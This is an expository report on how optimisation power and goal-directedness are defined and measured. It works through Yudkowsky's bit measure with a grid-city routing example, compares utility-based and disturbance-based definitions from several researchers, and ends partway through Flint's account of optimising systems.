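# Optimisation power and goal-directedness: what they measure, and whether they predict sudden growth in capability

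## What it means for a system to reach a target

Optimisation power and goal-directedness describe systems that reach a narrow target far more often than they would by chance. Optimisation power measures how unlikely the result would have been without the system. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal accounts for what the system does. The usual definition of optimisation power comes from *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, two 2008 blog posts in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and its risks, explained what he meant by "intelligence". These concepts are also the starting point for some arguments that a capable AI system's effectiveness can rise suddenly.

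A thermostat, a navigation app and a taxi driver all reach targets, but in different ways. A simple thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heater on below one threshold and off above another, which keeps the room near 20 degrees through a cold night. It doesn't use a weather forecast or compare alternatives. A navigation app uses a map with an estimated travel time for each stretch of road to compare possible routes before the car moves. A taxi driver who has worked in the same city for twenty years does some of both. She takes most turns from habit and reacts to what is in front of her, but occasionally she stops to consider whether the bridge or the tunnel would be better.

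This report addresses three questions about such systems. How should we measure their success so that we can compare the thermostat and the driver on one scale? Does saying that they have a goal explain their success, or only redescribe it? Can the answers help us predict how fast success can grow once somebody supplies a faster computer or a better map? The questions matter because of AI. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues that people's safety depends heavily on a machine's power to steer events and little on whether it is "really" intelligent.

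### A city with 184,756 routes

For most real problems nobody can calculate optimisation power exactly, as Yudkowsky concedes. It helps to have a city small enough to count.

The city in this example is 10 blocks wide and 10 blocks deep. It has eleven one-way streets running east and eleven running north, which cross at 11 × 11 = 121 junctions. Each street has ten segments between neighbouring junctions, so the city has 22 × 10 = 220 segments. Each segment has its own fixed travel time. A driver crosses from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. The time for a route is the sum of the times of its segments, and one route is faster than all the others.

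The number of routes follows from the one-way streets. A driver who can never go west or south must travel exactly ten segments east and ten north, in some order, so every route has 20 segments and one can write it as a string of ten E's and ten N's. To choose a route is to choose which ten of the 20 positions hold an E; the N's fill the rest. Mathematicians write the number of ways to do this as "20 choose 10":

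20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Here 20! (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1) is the number of ways to order 20 different steps. But the ten eastward steps are interchangeable, and so are the ten northward ones. Dividing by 10! once for each group removes the duplicates.

The textbook chapter *Pascal's Arithmetical Triangle* lists all ten routes across a smaller grid, three blocks wide and two blocks high, which is easy to check by hand. Six end with a step east and four with a step north. This split illustrates a second way to count routes. Every route into a junction comes through its western or southern neighbour, so the number of routes to the junction is the sum of the numbers for those two. On the ten-by-ten grid, putting a 1 at each junction along the south and west edges and filling in the remaining 100 by addition gives 184,756 routes to the north-east corner.

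The number of routes grows much faster than the city. *Central binomial coefficients*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives 6 routes for a city of two blocks by two and 137,846,528,820 for one of twenty by twenty. Doubling the side of the city from ten blocks to twenty multiplies the number of junctions by about 3.6, from 121 to 441, and the number of routes by about 746,000.

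Every driver in this city reaches the north-east corner after 20 segments, even one who tosses a coin at each junction, because no street leads backwards or out of the city. Arriving therefore takes no skill, so the target worth discussing is a fast route.

### Outcomes and how to rank them

The *outcome space* is the set of results that count as possible in a given problem. For the driver it is the 184,756 routes; for the thermostat it might be every temperature the room could have at six in the morning. Whoever analyses the system chooses this set, and the choice greatly affects how exceptional a result is. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which he estimates has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Cars of any kind are vanishingly rare among all possible arrangements of those atoms. The same Corolla is also exceptional when compared only with other running vehicles, or when the comparison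 is limited to the thousands of ways of putting together the parts of its air conditioner.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better, without measuring how much better one is than another. In the city, a route with a shorter total time ranks higher. Ties are allowed, but loops are not. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Yudkowsky mentions that evolution can violate this rule, when one variant of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. An observer has no ranking by which that cycle makes things better, and so, on his account, cannot interpret it as optimisation. An observer can write down an ordering for a thermostat (closer to 20 degrees is better) without supposing that the device contains the ordering or prefers anything in the ordinary sense.

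A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one road to the station always takes 35 minutes, while another crosses a drawbridge and takes 30 minutes with probability 0.7 and 50 minutes otherwise. Ranking shorter trips above longer ones does not settle which road to take. A *utility function* settles it by assigning a number to each outcome, so that one can compare the roads by their average utility, weighted by probability. A passenger who minds every minute equally might use minus the travel time in minutes. The drawbridge road then averages −36 against −35, so he takes the other road. Another passenger, who has a train in 32 minutes and a much worse one later, assigns 1 to arriving in 30 minutes, 0.1 to 35 and 0 to 50. The drawbridge road averages 0.7 for her against 0.1, so she takes it, even though she ranks the three times in the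 same order as he does.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of ways to quantify optimisation, traces utility functions to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's choices between gambles meet some weak conditions of rationality, the person acts as if maximising average utility. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, changes none of those choices, so only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. For example, one passenger might value cutting a trip from 35 minutes to 30 a third as much as cutting it from 50 to 35, while another might value it nine times as much. The review points out that one should therefore distrust any measure of success that changes when someone rescales the utilities, for instance by counting in seconds instead of minutes.

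### What would happen without the system

A room can be at 20 degrees because the thermostat works or because the evening is mild. To tell how much the system contributed, one needs a *baseline*, the probability distribution over outcomes assumed to hold if nothing were optimising. Yudkowsky calls these "unoptimized probabilities". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers two readings of the baseline, as what one would expect if nobody acted or after some default action. Either makes sense for the thermostat, but in the city a driver who does nothing stays parked at the south-west corner, so the baseline has to be some default way of driving.

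"Driving at random" has more than one reasonable description, and different baselines give the same route different probabilities. One baseline gives each of the 184,756 routes the same probability. Another assumes that the driver tosses a fair coin wherever there is a choice of direction. With coin tosses, the route along the south edge to the corner and then up the east edge has a probability of 1 in 1,024, because the coin must come up "east" ten times and the driver then has no choices left. That is about 180 times as high as under equal probabilities. A route through the middle that meets the north or east edge only at the last junction before the destination has a probability of 1 in 524,288, because 19 tosses must go the right way.

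People also apply their own baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for a solution that looks obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would have great trouble finding it, because they already expect ordinary human competence.

The coin-tossing driver follows a *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Her policy is to go east or north with equal probability at any junction with two ways out, and the thermostat's policy is about as short. A policy covers more than a route because it also applies at junctions off the driver's route. In the city, 100 of the 121 junctions offer a choice (20 lie on the north or east edge and have one way out, and the last is the destination). There are 2¹⁰⁰, or around 10³⁰, policies that fix a definite turn at each of the 100, but they produce only 184,756 routes. Policies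 that produce the same route differ only at junctions off that route, so the differences matter only if something pushes the driver off it.

*Search* means examining and comparing candidates before settling on one. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, distinguishes it from steering as one goes in *Selection vs Control* (2019). *Control vs Selection*, a later post by another writer, illustrates steering with a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards more heat, and search with an imaginary device that could teleport its user to any point and back until the target turned up. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, with no explicit target inside them. Many systems mix steering and search. A chess program, as Demski notes, plays a single game in which every move counts, but it considers many moves before making each one. According to *Search-in-Territory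 vs Search-in-Map* (2021), examining candidates on a map feels more powerful than steering and more like the work of an agent, though both bring part of the world into a smaller set of states.

*Search effort* is the computation used to find an outcome, which is different from how good the outcome is. Someone who chooses each turn by tossing a coin may find the fastest route by luck, while an app finds the same route after a long calculation. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a climber on a landscape with one hill and a climber on a landscape with many might reach equally rare heights, though the second seems to have done something harder. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which his measure was not meant to capture.

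### Why the measure is in bits

Probabilities in this field are often very small. In Yudkowsky's example, a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would produce nothing close to a play as good as Shakespeare's. Nobody intuitively grasps the difference between one chance in 10⁵⁰ and one in 10⁶⁰, but logarithms make such numbers manageable. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it, so the logarithm of 1,024 is 10.

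The habit of taking logarithms comes from the theory of communication. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured the capacity of telegraph lines and storage devices by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, and gave several reasons for doing so. One practical reason was that adding a relay, which is a switch with two positions, to a group of relays doubles the number of possible states and raises the base-2 logarithm by exactly 1. The logarithm also fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, because the number of things two cards can record is the square of the number for one card, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm. It also makes the mathematics simpler. Shannon called the base-2 unit a binary digit or, at the suggestion of his colleague J. W. Tukey, a bit.

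The same scale measures rarity. An event with probability one half has a rarity of 1 bit, one chance in 1,024 is 10 bits, and one in a million is almost 20. To combine independent events, we add their bits instead of multiplying their probabilities. Ten heads in a row is a 10-bit event, and ten more heads bring the total to 20 bits.

This kind of scale can mislead readers who forget that each added bit halves the probability. Going from one chance in a thousand to one in two thousand adds one bit, and so does going from one in a billion to one in two billion. Steady progress in bits is therefore exponential in rarity, and neither bits nor rarity measures how many minutes the driver saved. Optimisation power is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the system reached, expressed in bits.

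## Optimisation power as the improbability of the outcome

*Measuring Optimization Power* sets out the calculation in four steps. Rank every possible outcome from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, including that one. Divide by the total number of outcomes. Then take the base-2 logarithm and change its sign:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

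In the ten-by-ten city, one route is faster than all the others. The fraction of routes at least as good as that one is 1/184,756, so a driver who takes it scores 17.5 bits. A driver whose route is only just in the fastest 1% scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

| Route taken | Routes at least as fast | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1 | 17.5 bits |
| Second fastest | 2 | 16.5 bits |
| Edge of the top 1% | 1,847 | 6.6 bits |
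| Middle of the ranking | 92,378 | 1 bit |
| Slowest | 184,756 | 0 bits |

Counting works only if there are finitely many outcomes and the baseline makes them equally likely. Otherwise a probability has to replace the fraction:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome reached and P is the baseline. Suppose an unheated room has a one in 16 chance of being within half a degree of 20 degrees at 6 a.m. A thermostat that leaves the room exactly half a degree off 20 scores 4 bits. The score would rise if the thermostat got the room closer to 20 degrees, and could rise without limit if the thermometer were infinitely precise.

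The worst possible result scores zero bits, but a system that does nothing useful can score higher. A driver who picks one of the 184,756 routes at random has an even chance of scoring 1 bit or more, and averages about 1.4 bits. The difference between two scores is often more informative, because it does not depend on where the zero is set. Moving from the edge of the top 1% to the fastest route is a gain of 10.9 bits.

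The highest score any driver can get in this city is also limited, to 17.5 bits, while the fastest route across a city of twenty blocks by twenty scores 37.0. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else, which is true for a system that always finds the best outcome.

Bits also don't measure how important an outcome is. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, setting the switch to save the world takes only one bit of optimisation, far less than driving across town.

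Scores for unrelated problems add up if "at least as good" means at least as good on every problem. Taking the fastest route in each of two separate ten-by-ten cities scores 35 bits, because only one pair of routes in 184,756² is that good. Two trips at the edge of the top 1% would score 13.3 bits. But if the driver cares about total time, one superb trip and one mediocre trip may beat two good ones. Counting those pairs too brings the score below 13.3 bits.

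### The same route at 3 bits and at 40

The 17.5 bits depend on a baseline that makes all legal routes equally likely. An observer who assumes less might use all sequences of 20 compass moves as the baseline. Each move can go north, south, east or west, so there are 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ sequences, about 1.1 trillion. Only one is the fastest route, so it scores 40 bits. Most of the others run into the edge of the city or end at the wrong junction. Reaching the north-east corner by even the slowest legal route scores 22.5 bits, and choosing the fastest legal route adds the other 17.5.

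A local might use a different baseline, assuming that any driver in the neighbourhood knows the eight fastest routes and picks one of them at random. The fastest route then has a baseline probability of 1/8 and scores 3 bits. Every route outside the eight, from the ninth fastest to the slowest, scores zero.

With the coin-tossing driver as the baseline, the score also depends on where the fastest route runs. The drive scores 10 bits if the route follows the south and east edges, and 19 if the route reaches the north or east edge only at the last junction. So one drive can score 3, 10, 17.5, 19 or 40 bits without any change to the car or the driver. Saying that a system exerts 40 bits of optimisation is therefore close to meaningless without a stated baseline, and two systems' scores can be compared only if they use the same one.

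Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued about whether the baseline can be chosen in a principled way. One pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that reflected this difference would already have to contain most of what the measure was supposed to reveal about which tasks are hard. Another objected that the number of bits depends on someone's ignorance. A person who fully understands a system is not surprised by what it does, so for that person nothing would count as an optimiser.

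The second objection has a good answer, because the baseline describes what would happen without the system, so knowing about the system doesn't change it. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would otherwise have had a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy. The robot scores 11 bits, even if the person calculating the score is the engineer who built it and knew it would succeed. But if she lowers her estimate of the chance that the room would have been tidy without the robot to one in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. She can base part of this estimate on an experiment, by setting up the same mess several times and leaving the robot out.

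Removing the system is harder when the observer's other beliefs depend on it. In Demski's example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict the individual turns, but he expects to arrive on time because he trusts the friend. To get a baseline, he must forget the friend's competence while remembering the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would first have to identify the agent. It is also hard to match outcomes between the worlds with and without the system. "A tidy room with a robot in it" cannot occur in a world without the robot, so someone has to decide that it counts as the same outcome as "a tidy room".

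### Power without effort

A program scores 17.5 bits if it times all 184,756 routes one after another and keeps the best, and a program that finds the same route with a thousandth of the work gets the same score. A reader of *Optimization* concluded that the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if we ignore time and resources. This is correct when "best" means scoring the most bits, because no algorithm can score more than a complete search that finishes.

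Sometimes the outcome reflects how much computing time a program needs. If the driver has to leave within a minute and the exhaustive program needs an hour, she leaves without a route and the program scores badly. But a program that needs one second and another that needs fifty both meet the deadline, so they score the same if they find equally good routes.

Yudkowsky leaves effort out because it depends on who is searching. Natural selection works through small changes to DNA, which lead it to different designs from the ones an engineer would think of next, so a problem that stops one may be trivial for the other. Years later, another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* explained that power is what minds in a society observe of one another, since they see the effects of a search and don't care how it works. The same reader placed effort in the study of algorithms, where the choice of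 searcher matters a great deal.

An exchange about two computing tasks shows that the task with the higher score can be the easier one. Each task requires an output ten million bits long. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so a success scores less. Yet a beginner can do the first task in a line or two of code, while the second is hard. Yudkowsky answered that the first looks easy because a human sees the short program at once. The first task would be harder for a searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed. Somebody replied that the comparison changes again if the searcher learns how close each string came to passing, since it could then correct the output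 bit by bit.

I think the objectors are right that the formula leaves out difficulty, and I also agree with Yudkowsky that difficulty is a different quantity. A problem's difficulty depends on the feedback and methods available, and the formula includes neither. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter treat difficulty as a separate question and remark that nobody had established a formal framework that put problems and solution algorithms into a broader context.

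A harder case, from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, involves two buttons, one of which brings about the best of all possible worlds while the other produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same finger movement, but the first press scores enormously more against a baseline that covers all possible worlds. If the baseline is instead someone who presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco 0. That seems a much fairer measure of what the press contributed. The rest of the improbability comes from the existence of such a button, and any credit for that belongs to whoever built it.

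### Wealth, luck and borrowed skill

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and political power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A passenger who can afford the best taxi driver in the city gets the fastest route without knowing the streets. Another reader suggested that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, as when they buy a phone designed by clever engineers. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain.

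A reader of *Optimization* commented that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could produce only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" and not just "optimizers". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. On this view, the bits measure the whole process that led to the result. The formula gives no way to divide them among the people and tools involved, which limits its use for finding out what one component can do.

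Luck is easier to deal with, because averaging corrects for it. A single outcome is weak evidence about the system that produced it. Someone who picks a route at random and happens to get the fastest scores 17.5 bits for that trip, but the same method averages 1.4 bits over many trips, while the navigation app scores 17.5 bits every time.

### Impressive to whom?

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from what impresses people. He observed that people take ordinary human competence for granted, which in the city example amounts to using the 3-bit baseline instead of the 17.5-bit one. He thinks this habit partly explains why people claimed in 2008 that AI had made no progress. Programs that fell short of the "obvious" human solution looked worse than useless to them, even when the programs did far better than chance.

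Shifting the baseline doesn't fully capture impressiveness, because people credit a whole family of solutions to whoever found the general method. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was a single achievement for its programmers, even though it had to optimise each game separately. An app that finds the fastest route in each of a thousand ten-by-ten cities scores 17,500 bits in all, but a human who reads its code won't be impressed a thousand times. Yudkowsky thinks impressiveness is a poor foundation for a definition because measuring it would require describing how humans simplify a problem and at what level they tackle it.

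Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements to the measure in bits. The first is efficiency, and in *Optimization* he proposes dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used. He was responding to an AI researcher who wanted to quantify a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky counts these as resources, so a system that needs more of them to achieve the same optimisation is less intelligent. By this standard natural selection is stupid, because although it made the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, it used millions of species and an immense amount of time to do so.

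The second requirement is breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table if the rules had allowed any means of winning. Yudkowsky doesn't require success in every conceivable domain, which no-free-lunch theorems rule out because most conceivable universes contain no regularities for a system to exploit.

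Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compares this with other researchers' definitions of intelligence, none of which measures the result in bits. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which covers breadth but not the resources used. Ray Kurzweil defines it by the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's definition is the closest to Yudkowsky's. They define intelligence by the ability to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space.

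Hanson thought that dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense. An economist would estimate a production function, which relates output to all the inputs, and ask how much output rises when one input increases slightly. Yudkowsky partly agreed, admitting that the division was "handwaving". Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind's result is about a trillion times rarer, and he suspected that the second mind was much better designed. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind beats another if it does better with the same resources. He added that production functions need prices or some other common unit for inputs and outputs, and that a mind's memories and ideas have no prices. The definition therefore identifies the relevant quantities but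 doesn't combine them into an intelligence score.

### What a ranking cannot settle

Optimisation power uses only a preference ordering, so it has trouble with gambles. For example, the drawbridge road to the station takes 30 minutes with probability 0.7 and 50 minutes otherwise, while the steady road always takes 35. If the baseline gives 30, 35 and 50 minutes a probability of one third each, arriving in 30 minutes scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, 35 minutes scores 0.58, and 50 minutes scores 0.

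*Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends the measure from outcomes to actions by averaging the bits over every outcome the action might lead to. The drawbridge road averages 0.7 × 1.58 = 1.11 bits, against 0.58 for the steady road. The passenger who has a train in 32 minutes also prefers the drawbridge road, but the one who minds every minute equally prefers the steady road. Since both passengers rank the outcomes the same way, no score computed from that ranking could match both their preferences.

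Giving a stretch of time a single score raises a similar problem. Someone who has only ranked a room's possible temperatures can find the median of a night's readings but can't average them, because ranks aren't amounts. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers numbering the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on and treating the numbers as amounts, but finds this an unjustified hack. Using a quantile, such as the median, avoids the hack, but the choice of quantile is one more arbitrary setting.

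Alex Altair, a researcher who has tried to formalise optimisation, doesn't see any of this as a defect. He thinks optimisation just means that a system's state moves up an ordering, as in natural selection, and that utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between uncertain prospects. His position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up on scoring decisions made under uncertainty, which are most of the decisions people care about.

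### Measures that use utility

Yudkowsky himself suggested a way to bring in utility. An observer who knows the system's utility function, and the probable consequences of each plan, can rank plans by expected utility (the probability-weighted average) and count those:

plan score = −log₂ (plans with at least as high an expected utility ÷ all plans)

Scoring the plan rather than its actual outcome accounts for luck, because a reckless plan scores badly even when it works. The score still depends on the observer's probabilities. *Optimization* warns that if the planner knows more than the observer, for instance that the drawbridge never opens on Sundays, the observer will underestimate the plan. The observer can detect this when the planner keeps doing better on average than the observer expected.

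The baseline problem also recurs here, because someone must decide what counts as a plan. If plans are routes, the fastest one across the city scores 17.5 bits. If plans are the 2¹⁰⁰ policies that fix a turn at each junction, the share of policies producing a given route equals that route's probability under coin tosses, and the fastest route scores between 10 and 19 bits, depending on which route it is.

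*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a different approach, which keeps the count over outcomes but weights each one by how much better it is than the worst. With u for utility, p for baseline probability and w for the worst outcome, the score of an outcome x is:

−log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change this. But the review's goal was a measure that gives more credit for coming second out of three when second is nearly as good as first, and the formula fails to do so. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so with three outcomes the second best always scores 0 bits.

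The review also rejected the formula because it depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome never happens. For the passenger who minds every minute equally, arriving in 30 minutes scores 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe as bad as a million minutes' travel, with probability zero, raises the score to 1.58. The review describes this effect as driving the score arbitrarily low, but on the formula as it stands, the score approaches the ordinary ranking measure instead. The objection holds either way, because a disaster with no chance of happening shouldn't affect the passenger's score.

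Altair had earlier considered the gain in expected utility relative to its existing size. In the station example this amounts to:

(expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) ÷ |expected utility of the baseline|

If utility is minus the travel time, the baseline averages −38.3 and the steady road gains 3.3, for a score of 0.087. If utility is 60 minus the travel time, which represents the same preferences, the score is 0.154. One repair is to divide by the standard deviation of expected utility across the available actions. Rescaling utility then leaves the score unchanged, but the score depends on which actions one lists.

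John Wentworth, another researcher on the foundations of agency, arrived at bits by a different route in 2021. An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that some model makes probable and long descriptions to the rest. Take a model that says there is probably a house on a certain plot. In its code, a finished house needs few bits and a pile of lumber needs many, so building the house shortens the description of the plot. Wentworth showed that any utility function over finitely many outcomes corresponds to such a model:

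M(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

Describing x then takes −log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since Z is fixed, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. The expected length is the sum of two parts, the unpredictability of the outcome and the distance between the actual distribution and the model's. An agent that maximises utility is therefore, in effect, making the world predictable and similar to a particular model.

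This translation is elegant, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that it is no use as a measure of power, because the bits are just units of utility. Saving five minutes is worth 5 bits if the passenger counts in minutes and 300 if he counts in seconds.

Later in 2023 a sequel to the review showed why such attempts keep failing. It set six formal conditions for a measure of how much an action optimises:

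- A small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- An action that leaves expected utility where the baseline had it scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the correspondingly weighted average of their scores.

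Every measure that meets all six conditions is expected utility in some unit. The condition on mixtures makes an action's score an average of the scores for individual outcomes. The fifth condition requires this average to rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the outcome scores must then be the utilities themselves, apart from a choice of unit and zero, and the fourth condition fixes the zero.

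The sequel also had a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Expected utility fails this condition because it adds nothing new. The impossibility therefore rests partly on judgement as well as on a theorem, and a clever choice of unit that depended on the baseline in some revealing way could still turn out to be interesting.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six conditions. If the second-fastest route is within a thousandth of a second of the fastest, the fastest still scores 17.5 bits, but if the two tie exactly, its score drops to 16.5. A blind driver changes nothing relative to the baseline but scores 1.4 bits on average. The drawbridge road also scores higher than the steady road for a passenger who is better off on the steady road.

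Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed giving up the condition on mixtures. His idea is to ask how much one would have to disturb the baseline, at a minimum, to do at least as well as the action did. For the size of a disturbance he uses a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline p to another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) ÷ q(x))

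The divergence D(p‖q) is zero if p and q are identical, and it grows as q makes unlikely what p made likely. The score is the smallest D(p‖q) among all distributions q whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's. The distribution closest to the baseline that matches the steady road's average of 35 minutes gives 30, 35 and 50 minutes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its divergence from the baseline is 0.14 bits. A companion formula covers actions that make things worse.

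The measure meets the other five conditions, but oddly, it gives infinitely many bits to any action that guarantees the single best outcome, because matching that action means ruling out every other outcome the baseline allowed. The app would score infinity in a city of any size, as long as travel times were fixed and one route was fastest.

For the passenger who minds every minute equally, the measures compare as follows. He prefers the steady road.

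| Measure | Steady road | Drawbridge road |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| Weighted by utility above the worst | 0 | 0.57 |
| Gain relative to the baseline's utility | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| Wentworth's bits saved, counting in minutes | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Garrabrant's minimum disturbance | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The last three measures in the table agree with him, but the third changes if he adds a constant to his utilities, and the fourth changes if he counts in seconds. Garrabrant's is the only measure in the table that agrees with him and stays the same when the scale changes.

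All these proposals score a single act. The sequel recommended studying a series of acts next, hoping to find a rule like Shannon's, by which the information in independent events adds up. Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. In March 2026, *Defining optimization*, a statement of research problems in the theory of agents, reported that the field still had no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

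## Optimisation as reaching the same target despite disturbances

Optimisation power rates a result by how improbable it was, and ignores what the system would have done if something had interfered. A second family of definitions is based on how the system responds to such disturbances. For example, a thermostat and a timer that each control a heater might leave a room at the same temperature when the window is shut, and so score the same number of bits. If someone opens the window on a cold night, the thermostat runs the heater for longer, while the timer runs it for exactly as long as before and the room gets cold.

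### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. They replied that purposeful behaviour of the kind that interested them needs only negative feedback, in which the difference between where the system is and where the goal is drives a correction that shrinks the difference. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works this way, and every cause still comes before its effect. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't, because new information about the frog can't alter the strike once it has begun.

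Philosophers of science then tried to describe the pattern without tying it to one mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked for a match between response and circumstances, such that if the circumstances had been different, within some range, the response would have differed too and the outcome would have been the same. R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), called the ability to reach a goal by different causal routes under different conditions *plasticity*. Ernest Nagel, who developed his account from *The Structure of Science* (1961) onwards, paired plasticity with *persistence*, meaning that changes in the system compensate for disturbances that would otherwise carry it away from the goal. A dog shows plasticity if it can find its water bowl from any room in the house, and persistence if it sets out again after somebody picks it up halfway there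 and carries it off.

Nagel saw that a pendulum also seems to qualify as goal-directed, since it comes to rest at the same point from many positions and after many pushes. To exclude it, he required the disturbed quantity and the compensating quantity to be independent of each other. A heater can physically be on or off at any room temperature, and a thermostat is needed to link the two. In a pendulum, the displacement determines the force that pulls the bob back, so the two quantities are not independent.

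### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 that has no such condition. He defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move into a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when something perturbs it on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of all the system's parts. For a house under construction, the system is the building crew together with the timber, the blueprint, the site and the food supply. If a vandal removes a wall, the crew replaces it. Flint doesn't assume that the system divides into an agent and its environment, and he acknowledges that the concept is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor.

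His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it calculates the slope at its current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a fixed multiple of that slope. If the multiple is 0.05, each step replaces x with

x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2) = 1.4x − 0.2x³

The table follows two runs that start from 1. In the second, somebody overwrites the estimate with 2 after the fourth step.

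| Step | Left alone | Overwritten after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 1.3929 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 1.4096, changed to 2.0000 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 1.2000 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.3344 |
| 7 | 1.4142 | 1.3929 |
| 11 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 |

One step after the interference, the estimate is 1.2, which happens to be its value after the first step, so the run repeats its earlier steps from there. The interference delays the result by four steps but does no other harm. Few programs recover like this. Flint remarks that overwriting a variable while a web server is answering a request is likely to cause a crash or a wrong answer.

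Flint overstates the range of starting points by writing that the first guess can be any number. A run that starts at 0 stays there, because the slope at 0 is zero. A run that starts at −1 ends at −1.4142, the other number whose square is two. With the multiple used here, a run that starts at 4 alternates between positive and negative numbers that keep growing in size. So the basin has edges even in this simple case, and the calculation fails if a disturbance overwrites the current value with one outside the basin.

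A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the clause about perturbations is strictly redundant. The next estimate depends only on the current one, so overwriting the estimate with 2 is the same as starting from 2. A disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin therefore can't stop it from reaching the target, so the substance of the definition is the extent of the basin.

Flint compares optimising systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo, and how large they can be, without changing its tendency to reach its target. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if somebody moves it to another street, but not if somebody scrambles the memory that holds its code. *Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. A robot, for example, is easy to separate from the vase it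 moves.

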